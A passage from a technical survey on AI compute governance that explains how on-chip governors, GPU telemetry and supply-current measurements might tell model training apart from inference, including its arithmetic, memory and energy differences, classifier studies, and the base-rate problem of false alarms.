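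Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA removed the limiter with a new driver about a month later. When PC Gamer tested the driver on an RTX 3080 Ti, the card's Ethereum Classic mining speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second.

AI training would be harder to detect. Developers can change the model, the optimizer or the number format and still end up with a useful model, and no outside network will reject the result. But every training method has to change a model's weights in a way that improves its behavior. A detector based on that requirement should carry over to new methods better than one based on the kernels common today.

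### Matching a run against a trusted reference

A governor that has recordings of approved work does not need a definition of training. It only needs to check whether the current run matches one of the recordings. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for detecting whether an attacker has interfered with a GPU program.

The method first records performance counters, such as the numbers of instructions executed and memory reads and writes, while the program runs under safe conditions. A small marker function inserted before and after each kernel leaves a distinctive trace in the counters, so the monitor can split a long recording into kernels and compare each with its own reference. This keeps a delay in one kernel from spoiling the comparison for the others. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference exceeds 0.8, where 1 would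 be a perfect match. Four mismatches in a row raise an alarm.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested the method on 18 programs, including four image-recognition networks, and on two NVIDIA GPUs. When an attacker made a neural network skip some of its layers, the monitor detected this in 95% of cases on average, with false alarms in 2% of normal runs. The monitor also caught 96% of attacks that redirected a program to different code, with 9% false alarms. The false-alarm rate reached 25% for a sorting program with very short kernels, because the GPU provided fewer than 20 counter readings for each kernel. Other programs running on the same GPU also made the recordings less similar to the reference.

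*ShadowScope* also describes a hardware version, ShadowScope+, with a counter unit in each multiprocessor and a validator on the chip. It slowed programs by 4.6% on average and would not depend on the host's software, which puts it close to the position of an on-chip governor. But *ShadowScope* assumes that the program's owner wants the monitor to succeed and inserts the markers for it, and that the attacker is an outsider with no special privileges. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one with something to hide. As with the fingerprints of kernel launches, a match is informative only if someone has already established what the reference program does.

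Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied reference matching to a suspect operator. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the verifier records the electric current the GPU draws during that work. A statistical model learns what these recordings look like and flags anything different. Kimpson tested this on one H200 GPU running a small language model. The statistical model learned only from recordings of inference and idle time, yet it flagged nearly all training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. A classifier would have needed examples of training.

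A mismatch with the reference is evidence of undeclared work rather than of training specifically. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it, although prompt processing is ordinary inference. The monitor could also miss hidden training, without raising any alarm on declared work, if the reference recordings were contaminated with training. Running some known training as a test exposed one kind of faulty reference but not every kind.

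### Checking a declared meaning

The developer knows what each operation is for, so a governor could request this information and check it instead of reconstructing it. Jain and colleagues discuss a similar approach for virtual machines, called paraverification, in which the operating system gives the hypervisor evidence that it has handled a request correctly. For instance, when a program asks to load a file into memory, the operating system reports which memory changes carry out the request. The hypervisor can then check the loaded contents against stored hashes of the file, so it doesn't have to trust the operating system. However, the example depends on a trustworthy program making the request, which a treaty verifier may not have.

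Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to check AI workloads automatically: a programming interface that blocks forbidden workloads, software that infers a workload's properties from code and usage data, and narrow checks of specific claims the developer makes. Treaty proposals already ask operators to declare their workloads, but a governor could use much more detailed claims.

Suppose a developer declares that a kernel computed the weight gradient in the example above, and identifies the arrays holding X, G and the result. The governor can pick one of the result's 67 million entries at random and recompute it. This takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 16,000 FLOP, compared with 1.1 trillion for the full result. Checking 1,000 random entries takes about 16 million FLOP. If 1% of the entries were wrong, this check would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding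 at least one error, by the same arithmetic as for profiling one kernel in every 100. The governor would have to allow for small rounding differences and read the arrays before the program overwrote them.

This check confirms that the multiplication is correct, but it doesn't test the developer's label for it. A developer could declare the forward product of the second feed-forward matrix to be the input gradient of the first, and the arithmetic would still be correct. To test the label, the governor has to trace where the data came from and where it goes. A real G comes from a backward pass that began with a measure of error, and a real weight gradient is later used to change the weights. Each claim therefore has to be consistent with claims about other kernels.

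The declaration also has to be complete. A developer could describe every inference kernel truthfully and leave out the training kernels, so the governor must account for every kernel launch and treat unexplained ones as suspect. This shifts much of the burden to honest developers, who would need software that produces the declarations automatically, but the governor no longer needs to recognize every possible form of training.

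### Whether program meaning is undecidable

A more general objection to all of these methods comes from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "This program trains a model" appears to be such a property, at least if it means that the program takes in weights and returns weights with a lower error.

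No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it trains a model. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P and then, if P finishes, trains a small model. Q trains a model if and only if P finishes, so a perfect detector of training programs could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

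But a governor monitors only one run for a finite time, so it doesn't need to predict everything a program might ever do. If P is still running after a day, Q has not trained anything that day, and the governor can report this without knowing whether P will ever finish. A program can answer any precise question about a finite, complete record, if necessary by replaying every step. The replay might take too much computation for a small processor, but Rice's theorem does not address how much computation is needed.

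The theorem matters more if a governor must approve code before it runs, but even then it rules out only a perfect test for every possible program. A governor could accept programs that are on an approved list or that it can show are harmless, and refuse the rest. It would then sometimes refuse harmless code. For compute thresholds, advance approval may not be necessary, since a large run takes many steps and a governor could stop it after the first few thousand.

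Watching a finite run still leaves two difficulties. First, somebody must define "weights" and "training" precisely, in terms of arrays and operations. Second, the record must contain the answer in a form that the governor can read. Encrypted computation is the theoretical limit of the second difficulty. *NOMAI* (2026) describes a system in which groups of computers run the forward and backward passes on values split into secret shares, so a machine can contribute to training without holding readable weights or gradients.

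## How training differs from inference inside the chip

Training and inference share the forward pass, so any difference a governor could detect must come from what training adds, which is the backward pass, the optimizer update and the data those two steps need. These additions change the amount of arithmetic, the contents of memory, the direction in which data flows, and how the chip's activity varies over time.

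### Arithmetic

In the single layer described earlier, each of the three matrix products cost 2 FLOP per weight per token. Roughly the same count holds for a whole model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the forward pass at about 2*N* FLOP per token, where *N* is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights), and a full training step at about 6*N*. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives

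inference: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ = 14 billion FLOP per token

training: 6 × 7 × 10⁹ = 42 billion FLOP per token.

The optimizer update adds only a few operations per parameter, which hardly matters when a step covers thousands of tokens.

The rule leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, the part of a transformer layer that compares each token with the others in the text. Attention's share of the arithmetic grows as the text gets longer. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, it exceeds all the other arithmetic in training only when the text has more than about eight times as many tokens as there are numbers in the list representing each token. For lists of 8,192 numbers, the threshold is about 65,000 tokens. The backward pass through attention takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding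 model, so the three-to-one ratio holds for long texts too.

Training takes roughly two to four times as much arithmetic per token as inference, depending on the method. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The program needs no weight gradients for the original weights, so the arithmetic falls to about 4*N* operations per token. Developers can save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, and a complete repeat raises the arithmetic for full training to about 8*N*.

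### Memory

The difference in memory is larger. Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam is an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. In mixed-precision training, the program does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because rounding to 16 bits could wipe out small updates. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way of dividing this data among chips, gives the standard accounting:

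| Stored for each parameter | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 bytes | |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 bytes | |
| Average of the gradient | 4 bytes | |
| Average of the squared gradient | 4 bytes | |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Total for 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | 14 GB |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same figures. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can easily run this 7-billion-parameter model but cannot hold everything needed to train it this way.

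A governor can't rely on memory use to tell training from inference, because serving software tends to fill whatever memory is free. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default reserves all the GPU memory it measures as available, or 92% in an older mode. The KV cache gets whatever the model doesn't need. On an 80-gigabyte GPU, the older mode reserves about 74 gigabytes, even if the weights take up only 14.

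The extra cache lets the chip serve more users at once. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that, for a model with 64 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes 8 gigabytes, even with 8-bit numbers.

Training can take up a similar total amount of memory. Two chips that split the 112 gigabytes evenly would hold 56 gigabytes each, and intermediate results could bring the total on each to 74. A telemetry reading of 74 gigabytes could therefore come from either workload. A breakdown of the memory into weights, gradients, optimizer averages and cache would be more useful to a governor, but telemetry gives only the total.

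### Data flow

Activations are the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. During inference, a program can discard most of them as soon as the next layer has used them, keeping only the entries in the KV cache. Training uses the activations again in the backward pass, because the weight gradient XᵀG includes the layer's original input X. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse, so the program has to keep the first layer's activations the longest.

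How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing all the activations for a batch of 4 million tokens would take 84 terabytes, for a model of the same dimensions as in the cache example. That is more than the combined memory of 1,000 H100s. Developers therefore keep only some activations and recompute the rest during the backward pass.

Training accumulates activations in memory during the forward pass and frees them during the backward pass. A governor that tracked individual arrays could look for this pattern. The total memory use reported in telemetry may not show it, because PyTorch normally keeps freed memory reserved for later use.

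Training also writes to the weights, whereas a serving program only reads them once it has loaded the model. Under the accounting above, an Adam update reads 14 bytes per parameter (the gradient, the 32-bit copy and the two averages) and writes another 14 (the new weights, 32-bit copy and averages). For 7 billion parameters, that is 196 gigabytes of traffic. An H200, which can transfer 4.8 terabytes per second, would need at least 41 milliseconds to move it, and its tensor cores would be almost idle during that time.

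A test for changed weights would detect these updates, but it would also detect the loading of a different model, which overwrites weights too. The governor would have to check whether the new values were calculated or loaded from storage. Telemetry can't distinguish the two, because NVIDIA's memory-utilization reading covers both reads and writes.

### Arithmetic intensity

Performance counters can measure how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves. *Compression Trinity* (2026) gives the usual definition:

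arithmetic intensity = FLOP performed ÷ bytes moved to or from memory.

Engineers use this ratio in the roofline model, which estimates how fast a kernel can run. A kernel with low intensity is memory-bound, so the compute units spend much of their time waiting for data, while one with high intensity is compute-bound and limited by the speed of the compute units. The boundary between the two is the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, this is 989 trillion FLOP per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 FLOP per byte.

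The 67-million-weight feed-forward matrix from the earlier example shows where each workload falls. The figures are calculated for 16-bit numbers, assuming each matrix moves between the chip and its memory once.

| Work on one weight matrix | Tokens | FLOP | Data moved | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token generation, one user | 1 | 0.13 billion | 134 MB | 1 |
| Token generation, 32 users | 32 | 4.3 billion | 136 MB | 32 |
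| Prompt processing | 8,192 | 1,100 billion | 470 MB | 2,340 |
| Training, each of the three products | 8,192 | 1,100 billion | 470 MB | 2,340 |

Prompt processing and training have the same intensity here because all three matrix products in training involve matrices of the same three sizes, and each product reads two of the matrices and writes the third. According to an article in ACM Queue, a model in training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, as it does when it reads a prompt. The chip then uses each weight it loads for thousands of tokens.

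Token generation lacks this advantage because, for a single user, the chip has to read all 134 megabytes of weights to process one token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the computation at one to two FLOP per byte read, so the chip reaches only a small fraction of its peak speed.

Serving many users together raises the arithmetic intensity because they share the weights, but they don't share their KV caches. *PAPI* (2025) found that larger batches could make the weight calculations compute-bound while attention remained memory-bound. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) cautions that generation is not necessarily compute-bound when adding users stops increasing total throughput.

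Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity could separate training from other work. They measured training's range on an H100, then ran 286 non-training configurations, of which 101 (35.3%) fell inside that range. Prompt processing in 32-bit numbers with versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, matched training almost exactly. Older types of image-recognition networks entered the range as batches grew, and transformer-based ones entered it with one image. Token generation remained memory-bound.

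Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases, and 115 of the 286 configurations were prompt processing, so the 35.3% does not estimate how often a governor would raise a false alarm in a real data center. A chip that mostly generates long answers would fall inside the range less often, and one that mostly processes long documents would fall inside it more often. But the overlap rules out any test based on a single cutoff, however accurately the governor measures intensity.

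A series of arithmetic intensity readings is more likely than a single reading to distinguish training from inference. During inference, a chip both processes prompts and generates tokens, so its intensity depends on the mix of the two. During training, it does compute-bound work for most of each step, then switches briefly to the memory-bound optimizer update. A single reading taken during compute-bound work could come from either workload, but a series also shows when the intensity rises and falls.

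### Changes over time

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. Fine-tuning followed a nested cycle. Each forward pass produced a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass after it was longer and more variable. The optimizer update came after one or more of these pairs. Power also dropped at regular intervals when the program paused to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model on disk.

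During serving, prompt processing caused a short burst of high power, followed by a longer period of lower power while the model generated its answer. *AIMeter* (2025) measured a difference of nearly 90 watts between the peaks of the two stages on an A800 GPU. The timing of this pattern depended on when users sent requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) sent an H100 one request every four seconds on average and found that power rose sharply when a request arrived, stayed level while the model generated text, and fell when the answer was complete.

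The optimizer update has no counterpart in ordinary inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sampled an H200's supply current 10 million times a second and found that the update was the most recognizable part of training because it left a brief but deep dip in power. Such a dip would be expected from a phase that moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic.

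A governor's sampling rate determines whether it can detect the dip. An update lasting 41 milliseconds could fall between two readings taken 100 milliseconds apart. With one reading a second, the governor would mainly detect slower changes, such as checkpoints or training steps that last several seconds.

Serving a model can also produce a regular cycle, so a cycle does not prove that a chip is training. Wang and colleagues found that serving became periodic when they kept the number of active requests constant. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then a new group began. A company that uses a model to summarize millions of similar documents might produce a pattern like this.

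Serving software can also mix the two stages of inference. According to its *Optimization and Tuning* guide, vLLM by default splits long prompts into chunks where possible and processes them alongside other users' token generation. Memory-bound work also does not always use much less power. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which examined a laptop GPU and a small embedded one, points out that the memory circuits stay very active during token generation.

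Some of the clearest differences in power appear only across many chips. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. Training chips tend to peak at the same moment. Individual inference servers can also have high peaks, but they reach them at different times, so the figures are of little use for telling what a single chip is running.

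Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier with these problems in mind. Once it has identified a workload as AI, it uses the shape and timing of the signals, rather than the absolute levels of power and memory, to distinguish training from inference. How well this works has to be tested experimentally.

### Does energy use give training away?

An operator can change the timing of a workload, so a sign of training that no change of schedule could remove would be valuable. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is such a sign. In their view, an operator can move energy use around or do less training, but cannot bring the energy per token down to the level of inference and still update the weights. The argument rests on four premises:

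1. Training requires a backward pass.
2. The forward and backward passes together take three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone.
3. Energy use is proportional to arithmetic.
4. The governor can find out how much energy the chip uses per token.

If all four were true, energy use at three times the level of inference would expose training, whatever the schedule.

Nearly all training uses a backward pass, but zeroth-order methods do not. They make small random changes to the weights, run the forward pass and use the change in error to decide how to adjust the weights. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model took 239 gigabytes of memory with ordinary Adam but 151 with a zeroth-order version, or 74 with 16-bit numbers. Each adjustment takes several forward passes, so these methods still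 need extra arithmetic. The factor of three is also approximate, since LoRA and recomputation change it.

The link between arithmetic and energy is much too weak to support the argument. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates the energy of a request by adding the energy used for arithmetic to the energy used for moving data to and from memory. Token generation does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data.

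For a rough calculation, suppose an H100 running the 7-billion-parameter model draws 600 watts and reaches half its peak speed during training and prompt processing. During token generation, suppose it draws 400 watts and its speed depends only on how quickly it can read the 14 gigabytes of weights.

| Workload | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing | 35,300 | 0.017 |
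| Training | 11,800 | 0.051 |
| Token generation, 32 users | 7,700 | 0.052 |
| Token generation, one user | 240 | 1.7 |

Training uses three times as much energy per token as prompt processing, as expected from the argument. But it uses about the same amount per token as generation for 32 users, and about a thirtieth as much as generation for one user.

Measurements support the general pattern. Wang and colleagues found that energy per generated token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256. These drops are far larger than the factor of three that is supposed to reveal training. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured about 1.72 joules for each additional generated token in its tests, and prompt processing added very little to the total. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*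 (2026) concludes that inference doesn't use a fixed amount of energy per token, because the amount depends on the batch size and the lengths of the prompt and answer.

Even if energy were exactly proportional to arithmetic, a governor could not calculate energy per token from the nine telemetry signals, because none of them contains the number of tokens the chip processed. At 600 watts, the H100 in the example uses 2.16 million joules in an hour. In that time it could train the model on 42 million tokens or process 127 million tokens of prompts. Both jobs take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and produce the same energy reading.

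The governor would also need the model's size, because training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 42 billion FLOP per token, the same as processing a prompt with a 21-billion-parameter model.

The comparison is useful if both figures are trustworthy. If an operator declared that the chip had processed 42 million tokens of prompts with the smaller model, the governor could check that the chip had performed about 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The operator would need to explain a FLOP count three times as high. Performance counters would suit this check better than a power meter because they track arithmetic more directly. The token count would have to come from a record that the operator could not inflate, such as the batch sizes in a complete log of kernel launches.

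Without any of this information, a governor could still estimate an upper limit on training from the chip's energy use. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate and its maximum power of 700 watts performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. If it used 10 million joules in a day, it probably did not perform much more than 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model on about 340 million tokens. The limit would need a safety margin, because chips can do more arithmetic per joule at lower clock speeds or with smaller number formats.

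## How accurately training has been detected from one chip

Early research on recognizing GPU workloads aimed to help data centers run more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published labeled recordings of 3,430 jobs from a research cluster at MIT. Each GPU supplied seven readings, including utilization, memory use, temperature and power, about nine times a second. The challenge was to identify, from one minute of readings, which of 26 neural networks a job was using. Their most accurate method was right 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of a job, but 82% with a minute from the start. They suggest that jobs look alike at first because they begin by loading and preparing data. Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy above 95%.

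Coarse readings therefore reveal a good deal about a workload. But every labeled job in the challenge was a training job, so the results don't show whether the readings can distinguish training from inference.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' workloads to help regulators. It cited the 95% figure but gave three reasons for caution. The researchers behind that figure had mostly run the workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They had tried only a few hardware configurations. And a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Later that year, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) listed as unsolved how to classify workloads reliably without invading customers' privacy,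 and how to do so when customers try to disguise their work.

Everyday monitoring tools may not distinguish training from inference. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a tool that labels a GPU "tensor-heavy compute" when its tensor cores are active at least 50% of the time and its multiprocessors at least 60%. The label covers both training and large-scale inference.

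### Detection from telemetry

In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested the distinction directly. They recorded their nine telemetry signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, which spanned four generations and ranged from a laptop card to the B200, a data center chip. The workloads included training, training the researchers had disguised, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering.

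They cut the recordings into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and computed 166 features for each window. Some features describe a signal's level and spread. Others measure whether it repeats at regular intervals, or how fast memory use is growing.

A random forest then classified each window. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the examples, and the forest combines their predictions. Rahman and Tajdari trained the forest on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every run had been used for testing. They kept all windows from a run together, in either the training set or the test set, so the forest could not score well just by matching windows to others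 from the same run.

The main results were:

- **Accuracy: 98.2%.** This is the share of all windows that the forest classified correctly.
- **Recall: 98.9%.** This is the share of training windows that it flagged as training.
- **False-positive rate: 3.06%.** This is the share of other windows that it wrongly flagged as training.

Accuracy averages the results for training and non-training windows, weighted by the number of each. The three figures are consistent only if roughly 64% of the windows were training, a much higher share than a regulator should expect in a data center where training is banned.

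These figures cover the whole collection, including the disguised runs. On ordinary workloads alone, a classifier trained on data from all nine GPU models made no errors. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on each model after training it only on the other eight. It was right every time for eight of the nine models and more than 99% of the time for the B200. A verifier might therefore be able to use one classifier for many NVIDIA chips, including models missing from its training data.

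Unfamiliar workloads were somewhat harder to classify than unfamiliar chips. When the researchers left out one type of ordinary workload at a time, accuracy on the missing type averaged 97.6%. A new use of AI may therefore cause more errors than a new GPU.

The forest's success depended on how it combined features. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and applies a cutoff, reached only 89.8% on the same data. This is consistent with the earlier finding that no cutoff on arithmetic intensity could separate training from other work.

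### Detection from supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp used only one signal, the H200's supply current, which they sampled 10 million times a second. They clamped their probe around the chip's auxiliary power cables, so the readings did not pass through the operator's software.

They recorded 17 open language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference ten times and each of three kinds of fine-tuning ten times. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, ten times each, for a total of 930 ordinary five-second traces.

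Their classifier was also a random forest and, like Rahman and Tajdari's, it picked out AI work before separating training from inference. Most of its 30 features described how fluctuations in current were spread across frequencies, and none depended on the absolute size of the current. For language models absent from its training data, the classifier correctly classified 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI work, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

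The clearest sign of training was the dip in power during the optimizer update. Nearly all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200 cycles a second. A verifier could therefore use a slower instrument. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% at every lower sampling rate the researchers tried, down to 38,000 readings a second.

Their inference recordings contained only prompt processing, with the same batch sizes as training. This made the test harder in one respect, because prompt processing is the part of inference most like training. But the recordings left out token generation, so the 97% result doesn't show how the classifier would label a chip that was generating tokens. The researchers also made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update, which a verifier could not do.

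Both studies tested their classifiers on training disguised in ways the classifiers had not seen, and detection stayed high in most cases. Detection of the hardest group fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest group to at least 98% by adding a rule that directly checked for the optimizer update.

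### Later tests

In November 2026, Kimpson rebuilt the current-based classifier and trained it on the published traces. The rebuilt classifier used 25 features and about 200,000 readings a second, and reached 91% accuracy, compared with 97% for the original. The lower sampling rate probably does not explain the whole difference, since the original reached about 95% at a similar rate.

The more informative test used new recordings from an H200 running a language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson tried two versions of the classifier, one trained only on ordinary traces and one also trained on traces of disguised training. The table shows the share of windows that each version labeled as training.

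| Workload in the new recordings | Trained on ordinary traces | Also trained on disguised traces |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Token generation | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt processing | 2.4% | 100% |
| Disguised training, three runs | 100% in two runs, 0% in one | 100% in all three |

Both versions detected undisguised training in a much smaller model than any in their training data. Neither misclassified token generation as training, although their training data included no examples of token generation. These results are encouraging, but the version that caught all the disguised training also flagged every window of ordinary prompt processing. Its false-positive rate would be 0% on a chip that only generated text and 100% on a chip that only processed prompts. Kimpson adds that a verifier could not have known from either version's training which outcome to expect.

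Rahman and Tajdari's figures are consistent with a similar trade-off. Their classifier made no errors on ordinary workloads alone, but it mistook about 3% of the non-training windows in the full collection for training. Learning to recognize disguised training may have caused some of these false alarms, although the published results do not establish this.

Another 2026 study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, developed a monitor to detect training using only power readings from Llama models. The monitor rated training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, as similar to Llama training, and inference as much less similar. But it also rated the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, as less similar, and BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The monitor had learned the pattern of training one kind of language model, which would be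 enough for a rule about large language models but not for a rule about training in general.

### Base rates and false alarms

A regulator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the chip was really training. That probability depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all windows that are training.

Suppose a governor examines 10,000 windows and 1% of them are training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier flags

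100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 training windows

9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 other windows.

Only 99 of the 402 flags, about 25%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 times as many windows in which a false alarm can occur as windows in which a correct flag can.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

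| Share of windows that are training | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 64% (roughly the share in the experiment) | 98% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The same classifier can therefore look excellent in an experiment but produce mostly false alarms under a treaty that nearly everyone obeys. A day has 2,880 separate 30-second windows, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them for a chip that never trained. For 10,000 such chips, it would raise about 880,000 false flags a day.

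Flags may still be useful when only 25% of them are correct, if a flag only leads to a closer look. Kimpson compares a flag to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The first response could take little effort, such as asking the operator for a job record or letting the governor run a more intrusive check. Shutting down the chip automatically would be a mistake, since three out of four shutdowns would interrupt permitted work.

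For 90% of flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%. Demonstrating a rate that low takes a lot of data. If a classifier makes no false positives in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Rahman and Tajdari's collection probably has about 500 non-training runs, so even a perfect score on them could only show that the rate per run was below about 0.6%.

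In Kimpson's monitoring test, the monitor that compares current with recordings of declared work raised no alarms in 28 minutes of token generation. That period is too short to establish a low alarm rate, since the true rate could still have been as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. A classifier trained on examples of both training and inference raised three false alarms in the same period. Over more than eight hours of idle time, which is an easy case, the first monitor raised one alarm and the classifier raised none.

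### Repeated windows

Training runs usually last for hours or weeks, so a governor can wait for a pattern across several windows before acting. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raises an alarm only after flagging three out of five consecutive windows. On the test day, it detected all 188 training episodes that counted toward the result, typically three seconds after training began.

The value of waiting depends on whether errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the chance of at least three false flags in five independent windows is

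10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694² + 5 × 0.0306⁴ × 0.9694 + 0.0306⁵ ≈ 0.00027,

or 0.027%. The three terms cover exactly three, four and five false flags. By the same arithmetic, the rule would detect more than 99.99% of training periods.

But the false-positive rate could also be 3.06% because 3.06% of non-training workloads resemble training so closely that the classifier flags them in every window, while it never flags the others. Checking more windows would then not change the rate. The table compares these two extremes, assuming that 1% of periods are training and that no period mixes training with other work. The last column also assumes that the classifier misses some training workloads in every window and never misses the others.

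| | One window | Three of five, independent errors | Three of five, same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training detected | 98.9% | more than 99.99% | 98.9% |
| Other work flagged | 3.06% | 0.027% | 3.06% |
| Flags that are correct | 25% | 97% | 25% |

Real monitors fall between these extremes, and several findings suggest that correlated errors are common. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy hardly changed between window lengths of 15 seconds and two minutes. If the errors came mainly from random noise, longer windows should have averaged out much of it. In Kimpson's test, one version of the classifier flagged all 170 windows of a prompt-processing run, so no voting rule could have corrected the error.

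Errors can also cluster in time. When Kimpson built a small reference from a few minutes of token generation, the monitor flagged 11% of the rest of that recording but 29% of token generation from other days. The full reference, which drew on several days, flagged only 5 of 850 token-generation windows, and each was the first window of its recording. A rule that requires three flags in five windows would ignore those isolated errors, but it would not help much against a change that lasted all day.

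Repetition can work very well where errors really are independent. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a monitor that watches the power supply of a whole data center for the regular rhythm of training. The setting differs from a single chip, but the same statistics apply. For each five-minute window, the monitor calculates *p*, roughly the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training. It then multiplies a running total by

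1 ÷ (2√*p*)

and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 1,000. A suspicious window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a typical one with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Without training, the factor averages 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. Five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01 would be enough for an alarm.

A test that wrongly flagged 1% of windows would produce about three false alarms a day, since each day has 288 windows. The running total produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without training.

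The same simulations show that correlated errors can also let training go undetected. Each run kept the same rhythm all day, so a run that was hard to detect in one window stayed hard to detect in later ones. Against the most effective disguise, the monitor caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the total did not tend to grow, so the monitor would probably have missed them however long it watched.

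The low false-alarm rate also depends on the simulated windows being independent when no training is under way. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real facility could have a persistent background that causes false alarms for weeks. Permitted inference can also have a regular rhythm, like the batch jobs described earlier, and the hardware can add another. In their measurements, an A100's power management produced a cycle that repeated every two to three seconds.

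Adding training examples is a better remedy for correlated false alarms than collecting more windows. Once inspectors have confirmed that a flagged workload is innocent, the verifier can add recordings of it to the classifier's training data. When Kimpson trained a classifier with examples of prompt processing from the same GPU, it flagged only 4% of prompt processing, although it was tested on the same recordings it had learned from. This approach works best if a data center runs a limited number of workloads that change slowly. As with Kimpson's reference recordings, the verifier would have to make sure that the new examples contained no hidden training.

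### What the experiments left out

All of the training-detection results for real chips come from NVIDIA GPUs. The success on unfamiliar models suggests that a classifier could also work on NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test. It is much weaker evidence for chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, whose sensors and power management may behave differently. The two current-probe studies add little variety, since both used an H200 hosted by the same company.

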